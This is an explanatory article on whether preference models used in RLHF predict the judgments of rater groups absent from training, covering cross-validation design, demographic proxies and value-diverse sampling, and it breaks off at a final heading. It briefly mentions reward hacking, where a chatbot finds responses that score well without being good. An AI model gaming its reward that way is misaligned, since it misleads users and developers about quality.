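# Do preference models generalize to held-out populations of raters?

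## Preference models and the people whose judgments they learn

A preference model is a machine-learning model trained on people's judgments to score an AI system's answers. Each person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model gives higher scores to the sort of answer those people picked. Many papers call it a reward model, because developers use the score as the reward when they train a chatbot. The people who judge are called raters (annotators or labelers in some papers), and a model's rater pool is all the raters whose judgments were used to train it.

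The pool of raters can be small and rather unusual. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It chose people who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not with broader human values.

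A preference model may not predict the judgments of people outside its pool of raters. Using only 40 raters saves money, and it does little harm if users judge answers much as the raters do. If they don't, the model passes the raters' taste on to everyone who uses the chatbot. There is reason to expect some difference, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) assume in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that values vary with time, culture and context.

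### From a comparison to a score

In a comparison, a rater sees a prompt (the text a user sends) and two or more candidate responses to it. Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but developers often discard this detail and train only on which response was preferred. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by having labelers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The preferred response may still be a poor answer, because raters only judge it against the other responses they were shown.

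The usual way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the gap between the scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means even odds.

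Training works backwards from recorded choices to scores. Call the response that the rater chose y⁺ and the other one y⁻. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to narrow or reverse the gap.

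If 100 raters judge the same pair and 70 choose A, no single score gap fits all of them. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of the pool that chose A, 70%, which takes a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That share depends on who is in the pool. Suppose 80 of the raters belong to one group, of whom 64 chose A, and 20 belong to another, of whom only 6 did. The model scores A higher, even though 14 of the 20 raters in the smaller group chose B. If the group sizes were swapped and each group still chose A at the same rate, A would get 40 votes out of 100, and the same method would produce a model that scores B higher.

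Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This is harmless where people mostly agree, but where they don't, fitting the score amounts to holding a vote among the raters in the pool. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* also lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that the model combines into one number, and two groups can easily weigh those differently.

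### What the scores do in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because a chatbot trained only to maximize the score tends to produce responses that the preference model mistakenly scores highly. Developers can also use the scores without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

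Optimization can turn a modest majority into something close to unanimity. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues work through, the tuned chatbot's probability of giving response y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(β · r(x, y)),

where a larger β means harder optimization and a weaker pull back towards the original model. Take the score gap of 0.85 from the example, a β of 5, and a chatbot that originally gave A and B equally often. After tuning, it gives A about 98.6% of the time in a choice between the two, although 30% of the raters preferred B. Had the pool contained the two groups in equal numbers, A's share of the votes would have been 55%, the gap 0.20, and the tuned chatbot would have given A about 73% of the time. A difference of 15 points in the vote becomes a difference of some 25 points in what users see.

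### Human judgments beside AI feedback and rubrics

Human comparisons are no longer the only basis for rewarding a language model's responses. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward correctness directly. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and picks the better response. A language model can also grade a response against a rubric, a list of criteria often written for a single prompt.

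Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Rubrics have also made progress on quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists, and cites work in which rubric-trained systems followed instructions better than systems trained with preference models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference models as broadly applicable, but notes that they need preference data and can be opaque.

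Developers still use preference models trained on human judgments, and NVIDIA's openly documented models give a fair idea of their current role. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative preference model, a language model that writes out its verdict instead of giving only a Bradley-Terry score. Its training data included two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and a subset of votes from the public comparison site Arena, along with synthetic safety data. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after training on checkable tasks, meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The October 2026 model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) learned from several specialist "teacher" models. The teacher trained by RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second, which targeted chat quality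 and in which no other teacher had a larger share.

Lambert reports that closed labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI data in their latest models. Preference models trained on human judgments are probably now one component among several, and probably matter most for open-ended conversation, where people are also most likely to disagree.

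Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't settle whose judgment counts either. Somebody writes the rubric or list of principles that the judge applies, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is itself the product of combining people's preferences. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI data is consistent but has high bias. However, ratings from a pool of contractors can be an unbiased guide to contractors' preferences and still be a poor guide to everybody else's.

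### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Developers commonly judge a preference model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are comparisons not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. Random guessing gets 50%. Perfect accuracy is impossible where raters disagree. On the pair that split raters 70 to 30, for example, a model that gives each response a fixed score can be right at most 70% of the time.

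A single held-out set may happen to be easy or hard. Cross-validation addresses this by dividing the data into parts called folds, say five. The developer trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this with a new model until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five accuracies uses all the data, and no model is tested on a comparison it trained on.

In cross-validation, the choice of what to divide matters more than the number of folds. The easiest option is to shuffle all the comparisons and split them at random, but then pairs from one rater's ranking of responses to one prompt can land on both sides of the split. Ouyang and colleagues found such pairs so strongly correlated that shuffling them into a single training set made their model overfit after one pass. The same correlation would inflate the model's accuracy on the test set.

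Keeping all the comparisons on a prompt in the same fold tests whether the model generalizes to new prompts, but the same raters can appear in both the training and test data. InstructGPT's main evaluation is easy to misread because its test prompts came from "held-out customers". Those customers wrote the prompts, but the labelers who had supplied the training data did most of the judging.

To test how well a model generalizes to new raters from the same pool, researchers have to hold out some raters and all of their judgments, as Ouyang and colleagues did in a side experiment with five groups of labelers. This test catches a model that has learned the quirks of particular individuals. It does much less to reveal a skewed pool, because the held-out raters were recruited in the same way as the others. In the earlier example, a rater drawn at random from the 80-20 pool agrees with the model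 70% of the time, even though the model's accuracy is only 30% in the smaller group.

The hardest raters to predict are those from a group that contributed no training data. A rater group is a set of raters who share an attribute, such as an age band, a country or a profession. If nobody over 60 took part in training, the model can predict the judgments of people over 60 only from what those judgments have in common with younger people's. Older and younger raters may agree almost entirely about answers to a factual question, but they may agree less about advice on how to talk to an adult child who has stopped calling.

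A leave-one-group-out test trains a preference model on every rater group but one, measures its accuracy on the remaining group, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The test needs a record of who made each judgment, so datasets such as PRISM, which links ratings of chatbot answers to a survey of the raters, are useful for it.

The literature does not always separate these questions. Halpern and colleagues say a preference model must generalize to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. The last of these covers both the new colleague and the absent group. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes generative preference models as generalizing better than Bradley-Terry models, but the benefit it refers to is less "reward hacking", where a chatbot finds responses that score well without being good. This is generalization to new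 responses, and a model could improve at it a great deal without getting better at predicting the judgments of an unfamiliar group of people.

### Pluralistic alignment

Interest in absent groups is part of pluralistic alignment, a wider effort to build AI systems that serve people whose values and preferences differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that RLHF aims at an "average" human preference and discards informative variation. They distinguish three things a pluralistic system might do, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

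An Overton-pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. If asked about the streets, the system would present the arguments for each option: expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping things as they are. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

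Steerable pluralism means the system can faithfully adopt a perspective on request. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would consistently answer the question about streets with that priority. Sorensen and colleagues suggest checking this with human judges or with preference models tuned to that perspective. They warn that broad labels lead to stereotypes.

Under distributional pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents favor broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the system's answers should match those proportions when the question is repeated. This works better for simulating an opinion poll than for giving advice, since the system will often give common opinions even when they are harmful.

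Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim to any of these must name the people whose preferences define success. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and a second group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model's overall prediction of 50% is exactly right for the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

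## Choosing the groups and building the folds

### InstructGPT's five groups of labelers

The best-known test of a preference model on unseen raters is the side experiment in the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters on four of the groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They did all of this with three different random seeds. The models correctly predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of held-out labelers and 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices of labelers in their training groups. (An appendix to the paper has the labels on these two figures the wrong way round.)

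A drop of 2.8 points is small. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their preference models generalize well to labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". That qualification matters a lot, because the result doesn't show whether the models generalize to labelers from a different population.

All the labelers came through the freelancing site Upwork or the data-labeling company Scale AI and had passed a screening test. OpenAI checked how often candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. It also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked them for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Those who passed worked from the same written instructions and took their questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. Someone who ranked responses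 very differently from OpenAI's researchers was unlikely to be in any of the five groups.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had at least an undergraduate degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans made up 17%. None was 65 or older, so as far as the survey shows, no split of this pool could have tested the model on that age group.

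The split also did little to isolate the minorities that were in the pool. Suppose that 4 of 40 labelers are over 50, and that researchers randomly split the 40 into five groups of eight. All four older labelers land in the same group in only about 1 of 260 splits. In the rest, a model tested on one older labeler has trained on at least one other.

OpenAI also hired a second set of labelers who produced no training data. They came from the same two companies but didn't take the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers, and both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's at about the same rate. This suggests that the screening didn't select people with unusual preferences. However, the new labelers were judging the finished model. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of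 the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree when one model is that much better.

### When the people left out wrote the text

Holding people out can lower a model's score by far more than 2.8 points. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for which crowdworkers had written sentences or questions. From each dataset they picked five sets of five people who had written only a few examples each. For each set, they trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on everyone else's examples and tested it on the examples those five people had written. They compared the result with that from a random split of the same size.

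On OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five sets of writers. On the other two datasets, it fell in roughly half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and rose in the rest. The 23-point drop comes from only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but large drops for all five sets are unlikely to be due to chance.

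Geva and colleagues tested whether held-out writers' questions were just harder. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If difficulty were the main problem, adding these examples shouldn't have helped much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so the main problem was that the writers were unfamiliar to the model. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the variation there.

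People who write examples leave habits of wording in the text that the model reads, and some of those habits reveal the answer. BERT could often recognize the writers: for the five most prolific contributors to CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A rater, by contrast, only chooses between two texts produced by something else, usually a chatbot. A standard preference model gets no information about who is judging, so it can learn a rater's habits only as part of the pool's average. This helps explain why unfamiliar raters lowered the performance of InstructGPT's preference model much less than unfamiliar writers lowered BERT's.

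The effects of new raters and new prompts are hard to separate when raters also write the prompts. Labelers wrote about 6,600 of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's preference model. In the PRISM dataset, participants rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots. Testing a model on a new PRISM participant therefore introduces new topics and wording as well as new tastes.

### Choosing what defines a group

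The first step in building folds is to choose the attribute that divides the raters, based on which groups might be missing from the training data. A company that recruits raters in two countries should hold out each country in turn. One that hires crowdworkers to judge medical answers should test how well the resulting model predicts doctors' judgments. The attribute is best chosen before seeing any results, because a dataset that records 20 attributes gives many opportunities to find a large gap by chance.

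Which rater attributes matter most depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that gender, race, age and politics are linked to judgments on socially charged tasks such as spotting toxic language, but don't consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging how similar two words are. It also cites work in which moral values had more influence than geography on what people found offensive.

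Researchers can also ignore demographics and group raters by how they judge. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, do this in several steps:

1. A language model reads some of a rater's judgments and writes a short description of the values behind them.
2. A second model predicts how a person who fits that description would judge each item.
3. An algorithm searches 100 such descriptions for a few, say four, that together predict the raters' judgments best.
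4. Each rater, including any new one, joins the cluster whose description best predicts that rater's own judgments.

On a set of toxicity ratings, two such clusters predicted new raters' judgments better than grouping people by country did. On a survey of political opinions, four clusters beat grouping by ideology. The algorithm had no demographic information, but one of the survey clusters was mostly liberal and another almost entirely conservative. The toxicity clusters divided every demographic group almost evenly.

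Leaving out a cluster is a harsh test. The algorithm grouped these raters because they judge alike, so some loss of accuracy is close to guaranteed and only its size is informative. Researchers should also assign raters to clusters using one part of their judgments and test on another part, as Sorensen and colleagues did. Otherwise they will mistake noise for a difference in values. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Clusters are also harder to recruit from than demographic groups. A company with nobody over 65 in its pool can recruit some older people, but it can't easily advertise for people with a "narrow definition of toxicity".

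Each rater belongs to several groups at once. A fold that leaves out women keeps older men in the training data but no older women. Combining attributes defines the groups more precisely but leaves fewer raters in each. Two genders, five age bands, six regions and four levels of education make 240 combinations, or an average of about six raters each in a dataset of 1,500. It is usually better to leave out groups defined by one attribute at a time, then test only the few combinations that have enough raters.

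Rater attributes are also correlated. If most of the nurses in a pool are women, leaving out the nurses removes many women too. To separate the effect of occupation from that of gender, a researcher can compare this with leaving out the same number of women who aren't nurses.

Small groups give unstable results. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used toxicity data from 5,002 raters, 23 of whom were non-binary. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 7.5 points on those 23 people and about half a point on men. Merging two neighboring age bands is a reasonable way to get a larger group. An accuracy figure for an "other" group that combines every rare nationality is hard to interpret, because its members may have nothing in common.

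### Keeping raters and prompts apart

All of a rater's judgments must then go on the same side of the split. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Demographics* how misleading the results can be otherwise. They collected 147,297 judgments by 2,614 raters on five tasks, such as rating how polite an email is or how offensive a comment is. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating, with and without the person's age, gender, race and education.

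When the same people appeared in the training and test data, these attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. When everyone in the test data was new, the improvement almost disappeared. The model had learned to recognize individuals, which could be mistaken for learning about groups. Some raters had a combination of attributes that nobody else had, so the model could identify them, and its predictions improved mainly for those raters. For raters with common combinations, the attributes brought no consistent gain.

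Overlap in raters between the training and test sets is easy to miss. The 2025 paper *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, for example, puts each text in only one of the two sets but lets some raters appear in both. Its test accuracy therefore mixes accuracy on raters seen in training with accuracy on new raters.

Prompts also need to be held out. If 50 raters in the training data and one held-out rater all judged the same pair of responses, the model has already learned the majority's verdict on that pair. It will be right whenever the new rater agrees with the majority, which is weak evidence of how it would do on an unseen pair. All turns of a conversation also have to stay in the same fold, because each turn repeats what came before. Sorensen and colleagues used only the first turn of each PRISM conversation, which removes this problem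 but discards a lot of data.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, show how to separate new raters from new prompts. Their method, PReF, adapts a preference model to one person, and to test it they split the raters 80-20 and, separately, the response pairs 80-20. This gives four sets of data:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
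|---|---|---|
| **Raters used in training** | Training set (64%) | Validation set (16%) |
| **New raters** | Calibration set (16%) | Test set (4%) |

The percentages assume that judgments are spread evenly. Shenfeld and colleagues use the calibration set to learn about each new person, then measure accuracy on the test set. In a leave-one-group-out test, the new raters would be the members of the held-out group, and the model wouldn't learn anything from the calibration set. The validation and test sets both contain new prompts, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the raters.

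This design leaves only 4% of the judgments, about 4,400 of 110,000, for the test set. It also requires different people to judge the same prompts, which hardly ever happens in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues addressed this by using GPT-4o to simulate PRISM participants from their survey answers, with 50 simulated judgments for each pair of responses. Their PRISM results therefore describe simulated participants. With the real ratings, the calibration set would be nearly empty because new raters bring their own prompts. It would then be hard to tell whether a loss of accuracy came from the people or from what they talked about.

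### Three ways to train and one set of test raters

A random-rater fold holds out raters drawn at random from all groups. It helps with this problem because its members bring their own prompts too. It also provides the comparison needed to measure how much worse the model does when a group is missing from training.

Suppose that 1,000 people have judged 20 comparisons each, and 200 of them are nurses. The group fold contains all 200 nurses. The random-rater fold contains 200 people drawn from everybody, of whom about 40 are nurses. Researchers can now train three models and test them all on those 40 nurses:

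| What the model trains on | Raters in training | Nurses among them |
|---|---|---|
| Group left out: everyone except nurses | 800 | 0 |
| Random raters left out: everyone outside the random-rater fold | 800 | about 160 |
| Group only: nurses outside the random-rater fold | about 160 | about 160 |

None of the models has trained on the 40 test nurses. The first two differ in whether other nurses were included in training. The group gap is the second model's accuracy minus the first's, so if the second gets 68% and the first gets 64%, the gap is 4 points. Both models are tested on the same questions, so even if nurses asked harder questions than other people, this wouldn't distort the comparison as it would if one model were tested on nurses and the other on everybody. Dividing the 1,000 people into five random-rater folds gives every nurse a turn in the test set.

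The first two models have equal amounts of training data only because the folds are the same size. A common mistake is to compare a model that lacks a group with one trained on everything. If the group supplied 40% of the data, removing it would probably lower accuracy even if its members judged exactly like everyone else, because the model would have 40% less data to learn from. The number of people matters as well as the number of comparisons. Twenty raters with 800 comparisons each produce as much data as 800 raters with 20 each, but a model trained on their data learns the tastes of far fewer people. Contributions to the datasets in Geva and colleagues' study were very uneven, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Capping the comparisons per rater keeps a few people from dominating a fold.

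The group-only model has a fifth as much data as the other two, so two comparisons are useful. Comparing the models at full size shows whether a developer who wants to serve nurses is better off with 160 nurses or with a mixed pool five times as large. To learn whether nurses have distinct preferences, researchers should retrain the other two models on 160 raters each. If the group-only model is then clearly better than the one trained on a random sample, the pool's average is a poor guide to nurses' preferences even when the pool includes some nurses. If all three do about equally well, nurses judge much as everyone else does.

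If the group-only model also does badly, nurses may disagree with each other, which would limit the accuracy of any single set of scores, or 160 people may be too few. Training another model on 80 nurses would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy climbs steeply from 80 to 160, more data would probably help.

In these terms, Ouyang and colleagues ran only the second kind of training. Their 2.8 points are the accuracy lost in predicting new raters, recruited through the same process, instead of the raters who supplied the training data. A group gap measures the further loss when the training data includes nobody like the new raters, which their experiment did not estimate.

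### Are demographic groups a good proxy for people's views?

This effort is wasted if people's age or gender doesn't predict how they judge. The 2023 paper by Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues gives some reason to worry. Its title refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but many individual white raters may not.

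The researchers took 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic and compared three models. In the simplest, a shared language model reads the comment, and a separate small layer for each rater predicts that person's verdict. The second model adds a layer shared by everyone in the same group, with groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The third has the same extra layers, but with raters shuffled among the groups at random. This controls for the possibility that the extra layers help only by making the model bigger.

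Using the real groups didn't improve the models' scores. On women's judgments, the models scored 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On men's judgments, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for any group, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average.

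However, these models already had an average of about 17 training judgments from each person. Once you know how someone judged 17 comments, learning their age may not add much. Orlikowski and colleagues make this point, and note that group attributes can still help as a starting guess about an individual. They add that single attributes may be too coarse, and that they would expect larger benefits if the comments were about the groups doing the rating. A preference model has no earlier judgments from any member of a group absent from its training data, so we can't tell from this experiment how well it would do on such a group.

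The follow-up in *Beyond Demographics* is harder to answer, because the test raters were absent from the training data and their attributes still hardly helped. This suggests that, on those five tasks, leaving out an age band or a gender would often make little difference to the predictions. But the experiment tested whether models trained on a mixture of raters could use the attributes, and it didn't remove a whole group from training. The raters in both studies were all American, and neither study grouped them by country or profession. They also rated single texts, whereas preference models learn from choices between responses.

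Other evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while knowing the rater's identity made them worse. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each rater and places raters who label alike close together. On hate speech, white and non-white raters formed noticeably separate regions, and income groups were partly separated. This suggests real differences between groups, but the model had trained on these raters, so the result doesn't show that race or income would help predict a new rater's labels. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics added little to predictions except on the political survey, where party affiliation was very informative.

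A leave-one-group-out test is also meant to detect differences between groups, which can matter even when group membership predicts individual preferences poorly. In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 raters in the smaller group preferred response B, so assuming that a particular member preferred B would be wrong 30% of the time. Yet the relative size of the two groups still determined which response the model scored higher, and that score affects everyone. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that demographics are good predictors, but still think it can be important to collect them to check for disparities between groups. Finding a group gap near zero would also be useful, because a developer would then know that recruiting raters by age, say, isn't worth the money for that kind of prompt.

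## Choosing comparisons on which groups can disagree

A group gap can appear only on comparisons that the groups would judge differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, religious and secular raters will probably pick the same one, perhaps because it is warmer or better written. A preference model trained without any religious raters would then predict religious raters' choices well, and its developer might wrongly conclude that it suits religious users.

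The size of the gap therefore depends on the mix of comparisons. Suppose that leaving out a group lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points on pairs whose responses express different values, and has no effect on other pairs. The group gap is then 2 points if 10% of the test pairs express different values and 12 points if 60% do, even with the same people and training method.

The training data needs contrasting responses too. If every training pair contains two secular replies, even a model trained with religious raters can't learn that they like religious replies. It will do as badly on a test pair with a religious reply as a model trained without those raters, and the group gap will again be close to zero. Recruiting more widely doesn't solve this because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a dataset can have diverse participants and still let them express only a narrow range of opinions.

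### What people prefer and what language models write

Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow ordinary candidate responses are, using two value dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions).

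The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, which were everyday requests such as help with talking to one's mother, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts used one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position was the average of their scores.

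Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were ordinary, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics such as abortion and the importance of God. Holding out a whole country might therefore produce little or no generalization gap on these prompts, even if the countries disagree sharply about other things.

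Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models landed in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions.

Drawing several answers from a model didn't help much. Averaged over the models, a set of four answers to the same prompt contained a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

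The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so the 41% figure doesn't mean that the other 59% of people dislike what chatbots write. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, while random choice among the four options would give 25%. Many people evidently liked it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values. The survey is better evidence that people choose differently when the options express different values, and that ordinary candidate responses seldom do.

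### Negatively correlated sampling

The usual way to get four candidates is to ask a model the same question four separate times. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which works like this:

1. Give a model the user's prompt and ask for all four responses at once, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes the responses one after another in a single output, so it can make each one differ from those before it. A secular response in the set makes a second secular response less likely, which is the negative correlation.
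3. Split the output into separate responses and show them to the rater as ordinary candidates.

When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its independent answers with "Of course!" With negatively correlated sampling, one answer offered to talk through the task the user was avoiding, and another said that slowing down to enjoy a conversation is valuable in itself. Although the instruction for this sampling method mentions neither traditional nor survival values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60% across the 60 survey prompts, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to only 53%.

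To see whether this affects learning, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses. One set was sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B, one was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one came from Llama-3.3-70B alone using negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best matched a target value. The researchers then trained chatbots on these choices and had the same judge compare their answers with those of the untrained chatbot. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

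These are the win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected responses without a separate preference model:

| Target value | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's original answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
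| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

Three other methods and a larger Llama model gave broadly similar results, though the gains for secular-rational values were often small. The one clear exception came when the researchers only put examples in the smaller model's prompt. In that case, negatively correlated candidates steered it towards survival values less well than PRISM's original answers did (43% against 49%).

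Asking one model for contrasting answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that standard methods can't learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, since fine-tuning on those answers gave win rates of 60 to 65% for survival values. The same AI judge labeled the data and scored the results, so no human preferences were involved. I expect real raters to be harder to learn from than a judge applying one fixed criterion, so the weak results with ordinary candidates are still worrying. The good results are less conclusive because they cover only two value dimensions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments trained chatbots rather than preference models, but a preference model would have to learn from the same pairs.

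### PRISM and Community Alignment

Researchers who want to build group folds have few datasets to choose from, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026) still relies on PRISM. Zhang and colleagues have released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, built with negatively correlated sampling. In the table below, a comparison is one judgment of all the responses shown at once.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
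|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
| Collected | Late 2023 | 2025 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts that several raters judged | None by design | 2,582 with at least ten raters each |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through the research platform Prolific. They matched the British and American samples to census data and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four different models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model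 then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. These later answers were more alike in style and content, and their ratings were closer together, so the opening turn is the better source of comparisons for a test across groups of raters.

A data-labeling company supplied Community Alignment's raters, who came from the same five countries as the survey. They were instructed to follow their own opinions, and they picked one of four responses. They began with prompts supplied by the researchers and then wrote their own. In the first turn, three of the responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was a default Llama response. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling.

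Having more judgments per person makes it easier to build folds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) kept only raters with at least 20 responses and still had 2,387. But some groups remain small. Men make up 69% of the Indian raters, and people aged 55 or over make up about 8% of the French ones, or roughly 40 people. Older raters struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. Every rater needed some English, and most had a degree.

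The default answer in the first turn could hide a gap between groups. If most raters in every group like the default answer, a preference model can often be right just by recognizing its style. An easy way to check for this is to report accuracy separately for later turns, which have no default.

The prompts that many raters share are also rather tame. The researchers used Llama to draft them and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. Groups probably disagree more about some of these subjects than about travel plans. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but then other people didn't judge the same responses.

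### When leaving out people also leaves out their topics

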